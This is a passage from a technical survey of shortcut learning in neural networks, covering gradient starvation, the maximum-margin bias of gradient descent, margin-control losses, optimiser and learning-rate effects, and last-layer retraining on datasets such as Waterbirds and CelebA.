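In Waterbirds, the shortcut needs only a slightly stronger signal than the bird to be learned faster. The training set has 3,682 landbirds. Land backgrounds appear behind 3,498 of them and behind 56 waterbirds, a difference of 3,442. If the model applied exactly, the land background would contribute more than the landbird once its squared signal was about 7% larger than the landbird's. For water backgrounds and waterbirds, the figure is about 27%.

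The shortcut moves the model's outputs towards the correct label on majority examples and away from it on minority examples. If the majority group is large enough and the shortcut's signal is strong compared with the noise, the outputs separate the two groups almost completely.

Yang and colleagues also bound how much of the core feature the network has learned by the end of the nearly linear stage of training. They define a feature's noise-to-signal ratio $R$ as the spread of its noise divided by the length of its vector, and write $R_s$ for the shortcut's ratio and $R_c$ for the core feature's. If the classes are balanced and the minority groups are small enough, the core feature contributes at most about $\sqrt2\,R_s/R_c$ to the output on majority examples. If the shortcut's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, this bound is about 0.14, while the target output is 1 or −1. The proof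 uses the squared loss, so a dominant shortcut can hold back the core feature even without cross-entropy.

Yang and colleagues look for minority examples by grouping the examples of each class according to the network's outputs after a few epochs. They tried this on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs into nine broad classes and had no labels for shortcuts. After eight epochs, the groups showed that the network associated green leaves with insects, and it misclassified many frogs as insects. Yang and colleagues then labelled the backgrounds by hand and found that their method had identified 92.8% of the minority images, compared with 78.8% to 85.4% for three earlier methods.

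Early separation fails unless the network learns the shortcut clearly before other features. Qiu and colleagues tested this method and Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that an early version of the network misclassified. Both identified the minority examples in the parity dataset. On the staircase dataset and a difficult set of stacked images, the overlap between the selected examples and the true minority examples never reached half of their union. Retraining with extra weight on the selected examples did not improve worst-group accuracy. Stopping too soon can cause a similar problem. LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis implies that errors made before the end of phase Ib may be mostly unrelated to minority-group membership.

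*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) objects more generally that common methods summarise each example with one score, such as its loss, which cannot measure the strength of the shortcut and the core feature separately. A waterbird in a forest and a landbird hidden behind leaves might both have a high loss, but only the waterbird is a minority example.

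### Delay and suppression

When accuracy on minority examples is low partway through training, the core feature may only be delayed. In that case, the minority examples keep supplying a gradient, and the network learns the feature if training continues on enough data. But the feature may instead be suppressed, so that more training brings little or no improvement.

Suppression is clearest when there are no minority examples. In the earlier logistic regression with the enlarged shortcut input, training in very small steps on the core feature alone would bring its weight to 4.57 after a training time of 100. With the shortcut present, the weight reaches 0.69 in that time, and training a hundred times longer raises it only to 1.15. More examples of the same kind would not help, because the two features agree on all of them.

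Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem also describes suppression, because it compares the best solutions under weight decay. The gradient is zero at such a solution, so more training cannot strengthen the network's response to the weaker feature.

When the training set is limited, learning one feature first can suppress another instead of only delaying it. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments with a fixed number of parity examples, many runs never learned the core feature well, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. One likely reason is that memorising the minority examples removes the remaining error. The ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds already fitted every training image, so further passes over them would have provided almost no training signal, while new images from the group it classified worst would have provided plenty.

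## Why the shortcut keeps its weight after the training data are fitted

The core feature's slow start explains why a network uses the shortcut early in training, but not why it still uses the shortcut at the end. If the core feature determines the label, a classifier that ignores the shortcut can fit every training example and bring the loss as close to zero as any other classifier can. But gradient descent favours some of the classifiers that fit the data over others, and the ones it favours often use the shortcut.

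### The maximum-margin classifier

Training data are linearly separable if some linear score $w\cdot x$ has the correct sign on every example. Usually many weight vectors achieve this. Making any of them longer lowers the logistic loss, so the weights grow without limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore distinguishes the scale of the weights, which diverges, from their direction, which converges. Only the direction affects the predicted class.

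Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction of

$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The quantity $y_i\,w\cdot x_i$ is the margin of example $i$, measured in units of the score. Dividing it by $\|w\|$ gives the example's distance from the decision boundary. The shortest weight vector with all margins at least 1 therefore puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, which is why it is called the maximum-margin classifier. The loss has no explicit term for the length of the weight vector or for this distance.

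The preference comes from the exponential tail of the loss. Late in training, an example with margin $m$ contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-m}$, so an example with margin 5 has about 150 times as much influence as one with margin 10. If the weights double in length, the margins become 10 and 20 and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary affect the direction of the weights.

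The direction of the weights converges very slowly. The loss falls like $1/t$ after $t$ steps, but for almost all datasets the distance from the final direction falls only like $1/\log t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but the remaining distance only by half.

The theorem covers linear classifiers. *Position* (2026), an essay on how to do machine-learning research, cites an extension to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a power of that factor. The guarantee is weaker for deep networks, because the margin problem can have several stationary points and training may approach any of them. The essay also cites experiments on MNIST and CIFAR images in which margins kept growing after the networks had fitted the data.

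*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the linear result to explain why trained classifiers generalise, since standard bounds imply that predictors with large margins do well on new data. But those bounds assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, and a classifier that relies on a shortcut can also do well on such data.

### When memorising the exceptions is cheaper

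The maximum-margin rule can favour a shortcut because a large shortcut input allows smaller weights. In the earlier logistic regression, the core input is $y$ and the shortcut input is $3y$. We now add minority examples, whose shortcut input is $-3y$. With weight $a$ on the shortcut and $b$ on the core feature, majority examples have margin $b+3a$. The shortest weight vector that gives these examples a margin of 1 has $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$, with a squared length of 0.1. Using the core feature alone requires $b=1$, with a squared length of 1.

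The first classifier gives minority examples a margin of $0.1-0.9=-0.8$, so it misclassifies them, but it can still fit those in the training set by memorising them. Suppose each example has its own noise vector, representing details that no other example shares, with squared length 100 and at right angles to everything else. Adding 0.018 times this vector to the weights raises the example's margin by $0.018\times100=1.8$, from −0.8 to 1, and increases the weights' squared length by only $0.018^2\times100=0.0324$.

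The weights needed to use the shortcut and memorise $k$ minority examples have a squared length of $0.1+0.0324k$. For up to 27 minority examples, this is less than 1, the squared length of the weights that use only the core feature.

That comparison involves only two classifiers, and the maximum-margin classifier is generally neither of them. If the noise in the majority examples is ignored, minimising over both weights gives

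$$3a=\frac{9}{10+0.36k},\qquad b=1-3a.$$

| Minority examples in training | Contribution of shortcut | Contribution of core feature | Margin on a new minority example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.34 | −0.32 |
| 22 | 0.502 | 0.498 | −0.004 |
| 27 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

The best classifier follows the shortcut on new minority examples when training included 22 or fewer exceptions. With more exceptions, it classifies new minority examples correctly, though the shortcut always keeps some weight. The number of majority examples doesn't appear in the formula because a thousand identical examples impose the same constraint as one.

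The shortcut keeps its weight here only because the model can use the noise to memorise minority examples. Without the noise, a single minority example would require $b-3a\ge1$ as well as $b+3a\ge1$, and the shortest weight vector satisfying both has $a=0$ and $b=1$.

### Geometric and statistical skew

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines a puzzle in this noise-free case. Real classifiers rely on backgrounds even when an object's shape determines its label, but a maximum-margin classifier trained on all four combinations of shape and background ignores the background completely.

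To find out what was missing, the researchers studied only tasks that should be easy. In these tasks, the core features determine the label and have the same distribution in training and use. The shortcut is independent of the core features within each class and takes only two values in training. The classifier receives the two kinds of feature as separate inputs. Each condition rules out a simpler explanation for failure, such as a noisy core feature.

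Classifiers still failed on such tasks. In one, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a maximum-margin classifier to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They passed MNIST digits through a random ReLU layer to make the classes linearly separable, then added one input that imitated a background colour. At test time, this input always indicated the wrong class. The classifier's test accuracy fell steadily as the agreement between colour and label in training rose from 50% to 100%.

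They trace the failures to two kinds of skew. Geometric skew arises because fitting many varied examples with the core features usually takes a longer weight vector than fitting a few. A classifier can keep its weight vector shorter by relying partly on the shortcut for the majority and using the other inputs to correct its errors on the minority. The calculation above is an extreme case, in which all the correction comes from noise.

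Statistical skew matters because training stops after a finite time. Suppose, for the same four combinations, that both inputs have size 1, the shortcut is right on 95% of examples, and the logistic loss is replaced by its exponential tail $e^{-yf}$. The shortcut's contribution to the score settles near $\tfrac12\ln19\approx1.47$, while the core feature's keeps growing like the logarithm of the training time. After a training time of 100 (steps multiplied by learning rate), the core feature contributes about 3.8, and the shortcut's contribution is still 39% as large. After a training time of a million, it is 11% as large. The classifier stopped at 100 gets all four combinations right, but it could still misclassify an example with a misleading background about three times as strong as any in training.

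According to Nagarajan and colleagues, linear classifiers on easy tasks do not rely on the shortcut if neither skew is present. They count any weight on the shortcut as reliance, even if it causes no errors. With 50 exceptions in the table, for example, the shortcut still has weight, but the classifier gets new minority examples right.

### Larger models and worse shortcuts

Memorising exceptions requires spare capacity, so larger models might rely more on shortcuts. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this by varying model size in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). They weighted the loss so that each group counted equally, regardless of size. For CelebA, they varied the width of a ResNet-10. For Waterbirds, they kept a pretrained network fixed and fitted a logistic regression to between 1 and 10,000 random features of its output.

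| Data | Worst-group test error, best small model | Worst-group test error, models with no training errors |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Rises above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulated data | 28.5% | About 55% |

Average test error fell as model size increased in all three cases. The best small models misclassified some training examples, including 12.4% of the worst group for CelebA and 17.7% for Waterbirds. Without the weighting, worst-group error was high at every size, so a small model alone does not protect the worst group.

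The maximum-margin result explains why weighting stops working in large models. Multiplying an example's loss by 20 has the same effect, in the exponential tail, as reducing its margin by $\ln20\approx3$. This reduction matters when margins are small. Once a model separates the data and its margins keep growing, a fixed offset of 3 makes less and less difference, and the final direction is the same as without weighting.

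Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models favour whichever solution requires memorising fewer examples. Their simulation has 3,000 training examples, 10% of them in the minority groups, with 100 noisy core inputs and 100 much cleaner shortcut inputs. A classifier that averages the core inputs would be right about 84% of the time and would have to memorise the remaining 480 or so examples. A classifier that follows the shortcut would have to memorise only the 300 minority examples. With equal group sizes that number would rise to 1,500, and in that case larger models did better on the worst group than smaller ones. Larger models also did better when the experimenters replaced the shortcut signal with noise.

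The count is only a rough guide, because memorising some examples takes larger weights than memorising others. The core feature in the simulation is also imperfect, so the shortcut adds information about the label in the unweighted training data. The simulation therefore can't explain why classifiers use shortcuts when the core feature is perfect.

### Shortcuts without overparameterisation

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, found the same preference in a linear classifier with fewer weights than training examples. One input equaled the label exactly. Another, the shortcut, was ten times as large but agreed with the label only 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. They trained the classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

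The classifier reached 100% training accuracy but less than 40% test accuracy. After 50,000 passes through the data, its training loss was about $10^{-9}$, and its test accuracy was still below 50%. Puli and colleagues point out that such a small loss rules out a local minimum with high loss. The classifier used the shortcut for the majority and noise for the minority.

Their proof follows the same logic as the calculation with 27 exceptions. It multiplies each minority example's noise vector by its label, adds up the results, and uses a small multiple of the sum as weights. These weights raise each minority example's margin in proportion to the number of inputs $d$, but add only a random amount that grows like $\sqrt d$ to the margins of other examples. If the shortcut input is large enough, the minority group small enough and $d$ large enough, the maximum-margin classifier gives the shortcut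 more influence than the perfect core feature. It then does no better than guessing on new minority examples. The theorem does not specify its constants, so it cannot be used to calculate how large the shortcut has to be in a given dataset.

### Controlling the margins

A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature can give every training example the same margin, while one that uses a shortcut tends to give majority examples larger margins. Puli and colleagues therefore propose "margin control" losses, which stop rewarding a margin once it passes some value. They prove that in their linear task, with fewer input dimensions than examples, any classifier with exactly equal margins uses only the core feature.

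They tried four such losses:

- Spectral decoupling, which penalises the squared score.
- The log penalty, which adds a multiple of $\log(1+f^2)$ and so grows more slowly for large scores.
- The stitched loss, which follows the logistic loss up to a chosen margin and then turns back up as its mirror image.
- The damped loss, which multiplies the score by $1-\sigma(yf/T)$ before applying the logistic loss, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $T$ is a constant.

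The damped loss is lowest at a margin of about $1.28T$. Puli and colleagues give $0.278T$, but that is the damped score at that margin.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity. The first number in each cell is the accuracy when the training settings are chosen using group labels on the validation data, and the second is the accuracy when they are chosen using only class labels.

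| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.8% / 69.1% | 72.8% / 57.5% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7% / 71.7% | 75.2% / 53.3% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5% / 78.7% | 81.4% / 70.3% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| Log penalty | 78.2% / 77.9% | 82.8% / 74.2% | 68.4% / 66.8% |
| Stitched loss | 75.9% / 74.5% | 81.1% / 76.7% | 67.8% / 66.0% |
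| Damped loss | 78.6% / 74.8% | 79.4% / 70.8% | 69.6% / 65.6% |

All four losses beat standard training on all three datasets, and the advantage over Just Train Twice is clearest when no group labels are available. But each reported score is an average of only two runs, and the margin-control losses had separate settings for each class, which may account for part of the gain. The networks were also overparameterised, so the theorem about equal margins does not apply to them.

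When the model has spare capacity, equal margins no longer identify the core feature. In the comparison with 27 exceptions, both classifiers give every training example a margin of exactly 1. Spectral decoupling would not help there, because gradient descent starting from zero would reach the shortest weights that give all examples the same margin, and these are the maximum-margin weights in the table, up to scale.

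Lim and colleagues object that shortcuts can dominate even with controlled margins, and prove it for linear networks in the limit of a very strong penalty. The penalty keeps the scores near zero, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line. Minimising the loss plus the penalty then amounts to fitting targets of $y/(2\lambda)$ with the squared loss, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If no linear function gives all the examples in a class the same score, the best fit can favour the feature shared by the largest clusters. This is compatible with the equal-margin theorem, which assumes a core input that fits those targets exactly. Maximising the margin is therefore one cause of reliance on shortcuts, but removing it does not guarantee a classifier that uses the core feature.

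### Adam and SGD

The optimiser also affects which solution training reaches. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as fast as weights with large ones, which could help the model learn a neglected core feature.

For linear classifiers, a 2024 result shows that Adam minimises the largest single weight instead of the squared length. In the worked example without exceptions, this gives $a=b=0.25$, so the shortcut contributes three times as much as the core feature, instead of nine times. But under this rule, the classifier can also memorise exceptions without increasing the largest weight. If the noise of each exception is a separate input of size 10, a weight of 0.15 on it is enough. The shortcut would then keep its threefold advantage however many exceptions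 there were, whereas plain gradient descent would favour the core feature from 23 exceptions onwards. Earlier proofs, which keep a small stabilising constant in Adam's formula, give the ordinary maximum-margin solution instead.

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with Adam on neural networks. Its theory covers a two-layer ReLU network and two classes of points in a plane, for which the best boundary is bent. Gradient descent learns a straight boundary that uses one coordinate, while Adam without momentum learns a bent one that uses both. The proof assumes unlimited data and a linear loss. In a related experiment with finite data and cross-entropy loss, Adam's accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher than gradient descent's.

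The differences between SGD and Adam were larger when the data had a shortcut. In one test, a small network learned to tell the digit 0 from 1 and 2 in images with a coloured patch that matched the class in training but contradicted it in the test. Test accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam. On stacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 images in which the digit matched the class 95% of the time, worst-group accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam, which is still very poor. When the digit matched 99% of the time, worst-group accuracy was almost zero with both optimisers.

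Vasudeva and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained networks on four standard datasets. In MultiNLI, also called MNLI, the shortcut tested is that negation words often appear when the two sentences contradict each other. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | SGD, large batches | Adam, large batches | SGD, small batches | Adam, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.4% ± 3.3 | 76.0% ± 2.0 | 72.0% ± 0.9 | 73.4% ± 2.6 |
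| CelebA | 67.6% ± 1.8 | 77.2% ± 8.2 | 67.6% ± 3.1 | 68.2% ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% ± 2.3 | 71.2% ± 2.7 | 54.4% ± 1.6 | 67.2% ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | 62.9% ± 1.2 | 66.3% ± 3.1 | 43.7% ± 4.2 | 69.6% ± 2.2 |

Adam did better than SGD in every comparison, but on the image datasets the gaps were small or the spread between runs was large. The biggest gap, on CivilComments with small batches, may have little to do with shortcuts, because SGD's average accuracy there was also much lower (73.0% against 83.7%). The researchers also tried two learning rates for Adam in the small-batch runs but only one for SGD. They tuned both optimisers more thoroughly with large batches, but the best momentum settings for Adam were far below its defaults, so those results do not describe Adam as most people use it.

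### Large learning rates

Soudry and colleagues proved that every learning rate below a certain threshold leads to the same final weight direction. Any effect of the learning rate on shortcuts must therefore come from conditions their theorem doesn't cover, such as nonlinear networks, unstable steps or limited training time.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found such an effect in many settings. They trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on artificial shortcut datasets with 2.5% to 10% minority examples. They trained each network at a constant learning rate, without weight penalties, until it fitted all the training data. Accuracy on balanced test data generally rose with the learning rate, up to the point where training became unstable. The networks also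 kept more of their accuracy after pruning, which removes some of their units.

The same pattern appeared with Adam, and with a vision transformer fine-tuned on CelebA and Waterbirds. Changing the batch size, momentum or weight penalties did no better overall at combining accuracy, use of the core feature and pruning, and neither did two methods designed for hard examples or flat minima. Most of the graphs rescale each curve to its own range, so they show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. On ImageNet, accuracy varied only between about 62.5% and 64%.

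Barsbey and colleagues propose that large steps make a network overconfident in the shortcut. When the shortcut contributes a score of 1, a minority example has about 4 times the loss of a majority example, and at a score of 5 it has about 750 times the loss. The minority examples then dominate the minibatch and push the network away from the shortcut. The push on the weights grows less than the loss ratio does, because the logistic loss has a slope of at most 1. At a score of 5, the slope for a minority example is about 150 times the slope for a majority one, which is still enough for the minority to outweigh the majority when 5% of examples are exceptions.

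Their evidence for this mechanism is that networks in which minority examples reached a larger share of the loss during training also had higher test accuracy. But the learning rate changed both, so the correlation does not show that one caused the other. They acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete.

Puli and colleagues explain the benefit in almost the opposite way. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and weight decay moved the worst-group accuracy of standard training by more than 20 points. They suggest that large values of both make training unstable, which keeps margins from growing, whereas Barsbey and colleagues' explanation depends on scores growing quickly. Both explanations could be right because the experiments differed. Puli and colleagues' best model used strong weight decay and stopped training at a loss of about 0.4 in both the majority and minority groups, long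 before it had fitted the data closely. Barsbey and colleagues mostly used no weight decay and trained until no errors remained.

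## Core features that are learned but not used

A network whose predictions follow the shortcut may still compute the core feature internally. In most classifiers, the earlier layers turn an input $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, its internal features, and a final linear layer turns those into a score:

$$f(x)=v\cdot h(x)+b.$$

The core feature can affect the score only if $h(x)$ contains information about it and the final-layer weights $v$ use that information. The feature is absent if $h(x)$ has no usable information about it, present but underweighted if a linear classifier could recover it from $h(x)$ but the final layer gives it too little weight, and used if it largely determines the predictions. Retraining the final layer is enough to fix an underweighted feature, but an absent one requires more training of the earlier layers.

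### Last-layer retraining

Accuracy on the minority groups alone can't distinguish an absent feature from an underweighted one, because it is low in both cases. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish them with a procedure they call deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network as usual on the original data, including the shortcut.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze the others.
3. Compute $h(x)$ for a small set of held-out examples in which all groups are the same size.
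4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the labels from $h(x)$, and use it as the new final layer.
5. Compare worst-group accuracy before and after.

| State of the core feature | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Low | Low |
| Present but underweighted | Low | High |
| Used | High | High |

The balanced groups remove the reason to use the shortcut. Suppose the core feature contributes $\gamma_c$ to the score for the correct class, and the shortcut adds $\gamma_s$ on majority examples and subtracts it on minority ones. Qiu and colleagues analyse this case, where the loss for a majority share $q$ is

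$$q\log\left(1+e^{-(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)}\right)+(1-q)\log\left(1+e^{-(\gamma_c-\gamma_s)}\right).$$

With $q=0.95$, the best value of $\gamma_s$ is 2.94 if the core feature contributes nothing, and it stays above 1.47 however large $\gamma_c$ becomes. With $q=0.5$, the best value is zero for any positive $\gamma_c$.

For Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the final layer on about 500 images. The network has 2,048 internal features, so they penalised the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. They also averaged the weights from ten balanced subsets. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 87.7% without the penalty.

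| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fall because they weight the groups by their share of the training data, where the shortcut helps.

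Some of the gain comes from the balanced images themselves. When Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned an entire ImageNet-pretrained network on the balanced images alone, its worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. Ordinary training on the full dataset followed by retraining was only about four points better.

In another of their tests, which needed no retraining, they took a network trained on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird, and replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94.0%. The score for a whole image was also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The bird therefore contributed to the original network's score, but a conflicting background could outweigh it.

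### What robust training changes

If ordinary training already produces good internal features, methods designed to improve performance on the worst-performing group may work mainly by improving the final layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) tested this by retraining the final layers of networks trained with different methods, including group DRO, which minimises the loss on the group where it is highest.

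| Training on Waterbirds | Worst group, before retraining | Worst group, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Across their six image and text datasets, none of the robust methods they tried beat standard training by more than one or two points after final-layer retraining. Retraining barely improved the best group DRO networks on most datasets, which suggests that their final layers were already close to optimal.

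Weight decay had a similar effect on CelebA. Of the settings Izmailov and colleagues tried, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest after it. Weight decay reduced the final layer's reliance on the shortcut without improving the internal features.

### Separate units for the core feature and the shortcut

Retraining the final layer is easier if different units represent the two features. Qiu and colleagues observed this division in two-layer networks trained on parities and staircases. Late in training, some units had their largest weights on the shortcut's inputs and others on the core feature's inputs. Nearly all the shortcut units kept responding to the shortcut, while the core units developed gradually. Retraining the final layer on balanced data mainly reduced its weights on the shortcut units.

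Their theory gives one reason why shortcut units do not switch to the core feature. A unit gets no gradient on the core inputs if its weight on each shortcut input is larger than its core weights combined, as happens at the local minimum in the XOR example.

The evidence from image networks is less direct, because researchers can't tell from a unit's weights whether it responds to a bird or a lake. Qiu and colleagues therefore retrained the final layer twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the shortcut. Few units had large weights in both retrained layers, but a unit with a large weight in only one may still respond to both features.

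The shortcut units can also persist after the network has learned the core feature. When the shortcut agreed with the label on a large share of examples, it remained easy to recover from the internal features even after long training. When it agreed on about 60% of examples, it became harder to recover as the network learned the core feature.

### Features inherited from pretraining

A feature that a linear classifier can recover did not necessarily come from training on the task. The networks in the Waterbirds experiments were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the effects of pretraining and task training by leaving out one or the other.

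| Source of the internal features | Waterbirds, worst group after retraining | CelebA, worst group after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Task only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, then task | 92.9% | 88.3% |

On Waterbirds, most of the features that retraining recovers come from pretraining, because the dataset's 4,795 training images are too few to learn good bird features from scratch. CelebA's much larger training set matters more, and retraining raised a network without pretraining from 39.8% to 85.0%.

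Larger pretrained networks make the problem with Waterbirds worse. Izmailov and colleagues used ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, including many of the bird types in Waterbirds. Retraining the last layer gave 94.0% accuracy in the worst group when the earlier layers had not been trained on Waterbirds and 94.3% when they had. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of feature learning.

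A feature can be recoverable even from the outputs of an untrained network. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) fitted classifiers to the outputs of networks with random weights, using data from nuclear-physics detectors, and these classifiers did substantially better than a naive one. Establishing what training on the task added therefore requires comparisons with untrained networks and with networks that were only pretrained.

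As a further control on the fitted classifier, *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) counts a feature as encoded only if a linear model predicts it clearly better than it predicts shuffled or random targets.

### When the core feature is noisier than the shortcut

Ordinary training can also damage useful features that the network already has. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse a two-layer linear network with the squared loss. The core feature predicts the target with noise of variance $\eta_c^2$, and the shortcut equals the target plus noise of variance $\eta_s^2$. The lowest training loss gives the core feature a share

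$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2+\eta_s^2}$$

of the weight and the shortcut the rest.

Suppose the network has only one internal feature, which combines the two in these proportions. Retraining can only rescale it. If the core noise has half the standard deviation of the shortcut noise, $\alpha$ is 0.8, and multiplying by 1.25 restores the core feature's full weight while leaving the shortcut with a weight of 0.25. If the core noise has twice the standard deviation, $\alpha$ is 0.2, and restoring the core feature means multiplying by five, which gives the shortcut a weight of 4. This makes predictions much worse on test data, where the shortcut is pure noise.

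For wider networks, Ye and colleagues prove that when the core feature is less noisy than the spurious feature, the error after long training and retraining is at most $1+\eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$ times the best possible error. When the core feature is noisier, the error stays above the best possible error no matter how long training continues.

They tested this on Waterbirds by flipping labels, which adds noise to the core feature, while keeping the background mismatched with the label in 5% of images. They then retrained the final layer and measured worst-group accuracy on correctly labelled images.

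| Core noise | ImageNet features only | Features after ordinary training | Freeze then Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| 4% | 92.6% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| 6% | 93.0% | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| 10% | 93.1% | 87.6% | 92.4% |

Ye and colleagues found that training on the task became harmful once the core feature was noisier than the background. Their method, Freeze then Train, takes a quarter of the internal features from the pretrained network, selecting them without labels and freezing them, and trains the rest as usual. This avoids most of the damage but does slightly worse when the labels are clean. The accuracies are not comparable with those of Kirichenko and colleagues, because Ye and colleagues define groups by background alone.

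On stacked digits and photographs, ordinary training raised accuracy after retraining by as much as 6.7 points or lowered it by as much as 12, depending on which feature was noisier.

### Entangled features

Some pretrained networks do not have separate units for the core feature and the shortcut. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear classifier to the internal features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, using the ordinary Waterbirds training data. Keeping only the 100 units that responded most to the bird's pixels compared with the background raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%.

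A linear transformation that separated information about the bird and the background did better, and it reached 81.7% when combined with a further reduction to 20 dimensions. This was close to the 82.9% that Darbinyan and colleagues obtained by fitting the classifier to data with balanced backgrounds. The transformation required group labels for the training images. In DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, removing background-focused units did not help, probably because individual units mixed information about the bird and the background.

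Such mixing does not prevent last-layer retraining from working, because retraining can use any linear combination of units. But a network can represent a feature in a form that no linear classifier recovers. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that this can happen under superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Low accuracy after retraining therefore doesn't prove that the core feature is absent.

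The same paper notes that almost any smooth target can be recovered linearly from enough random features, so recovering a feature with high accuracy does not show that the network organises its inputs around it. It also does not show that the original network used the feature. According to *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), researchers can test whether it did by changing the internal features and measuring the effect on the network's performance.

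### Gradient starvation and recoverable features

These results are compatible with gradient starvation, even though a shortcut there weakens the training signal for the core feature. A weak signal can leave the core feature with little weight in the final layer without removing it from the layers below. In the earlier logistic regression with the enlarged shortcut input, the core feature contributed only a ninth as much as the shortcut, but it was still available as an input, and refitting the weights on balanced data would recover it completely.

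Starvation can also affect the internal features of deep networks, and the strength of the correlation matters a great deal. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network to sort coloured digits into five classes, each with its own usual colour. When colour and class were uncorrelated, the network's worst-group accuracy was 94.5%.

| Images with the usual colour | Worst group, before retraining | Worst group, after retraining |
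|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

At 95%, the network had learned the digits' shapes almost as well as it did without the shortcut, though it often didn't use them in its predictions. At 100%, retraining still recovered much of the shape information, but some was clearly lost.

A perfect shortcut can interfere more with learning the core feature when that feature is complex. Another experiment used stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, with the digit on top as the shortcut. When the digit always agreed with the picture below, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Retraining recovered the core feature well if the lower picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck.

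Kirichenko and colleagues compared this with retraining a network that had been trained only on the top digits. That network reached 92.5% on the lower digits, 92.1% on the clothing and 61.4% on the photographs. Training on the whole images gave a clear advantage only for the lower digits, where it led to 99% accuracy. With a perfect shortcut, the good result on clothing may therefore come from general-purpose features learned while training to classify the top digit. When the shortcut agreed with the label on 95% or 99% of the images, retraining the network trained on whole images gave higher accuracy than the comparison for all three kinds of picture.

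Pretraining reduces the effect of starvation because the network starts with useful features and training only has to preserve them. This may be why Izmailov and colleagues found that training length had little effect on accuracy after retraining. A network that starts from random weights has to build the core feature from the weakened signal. Qiu and colleagues trained such networks on new examples throughout, and the networks eventually learned the core feature. Retraining helped most early in these experiments, when the network had begun to represent the core feature but still gave the shortcut most of the weight.

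## Engineered inputs that make the intended solution easier to learn

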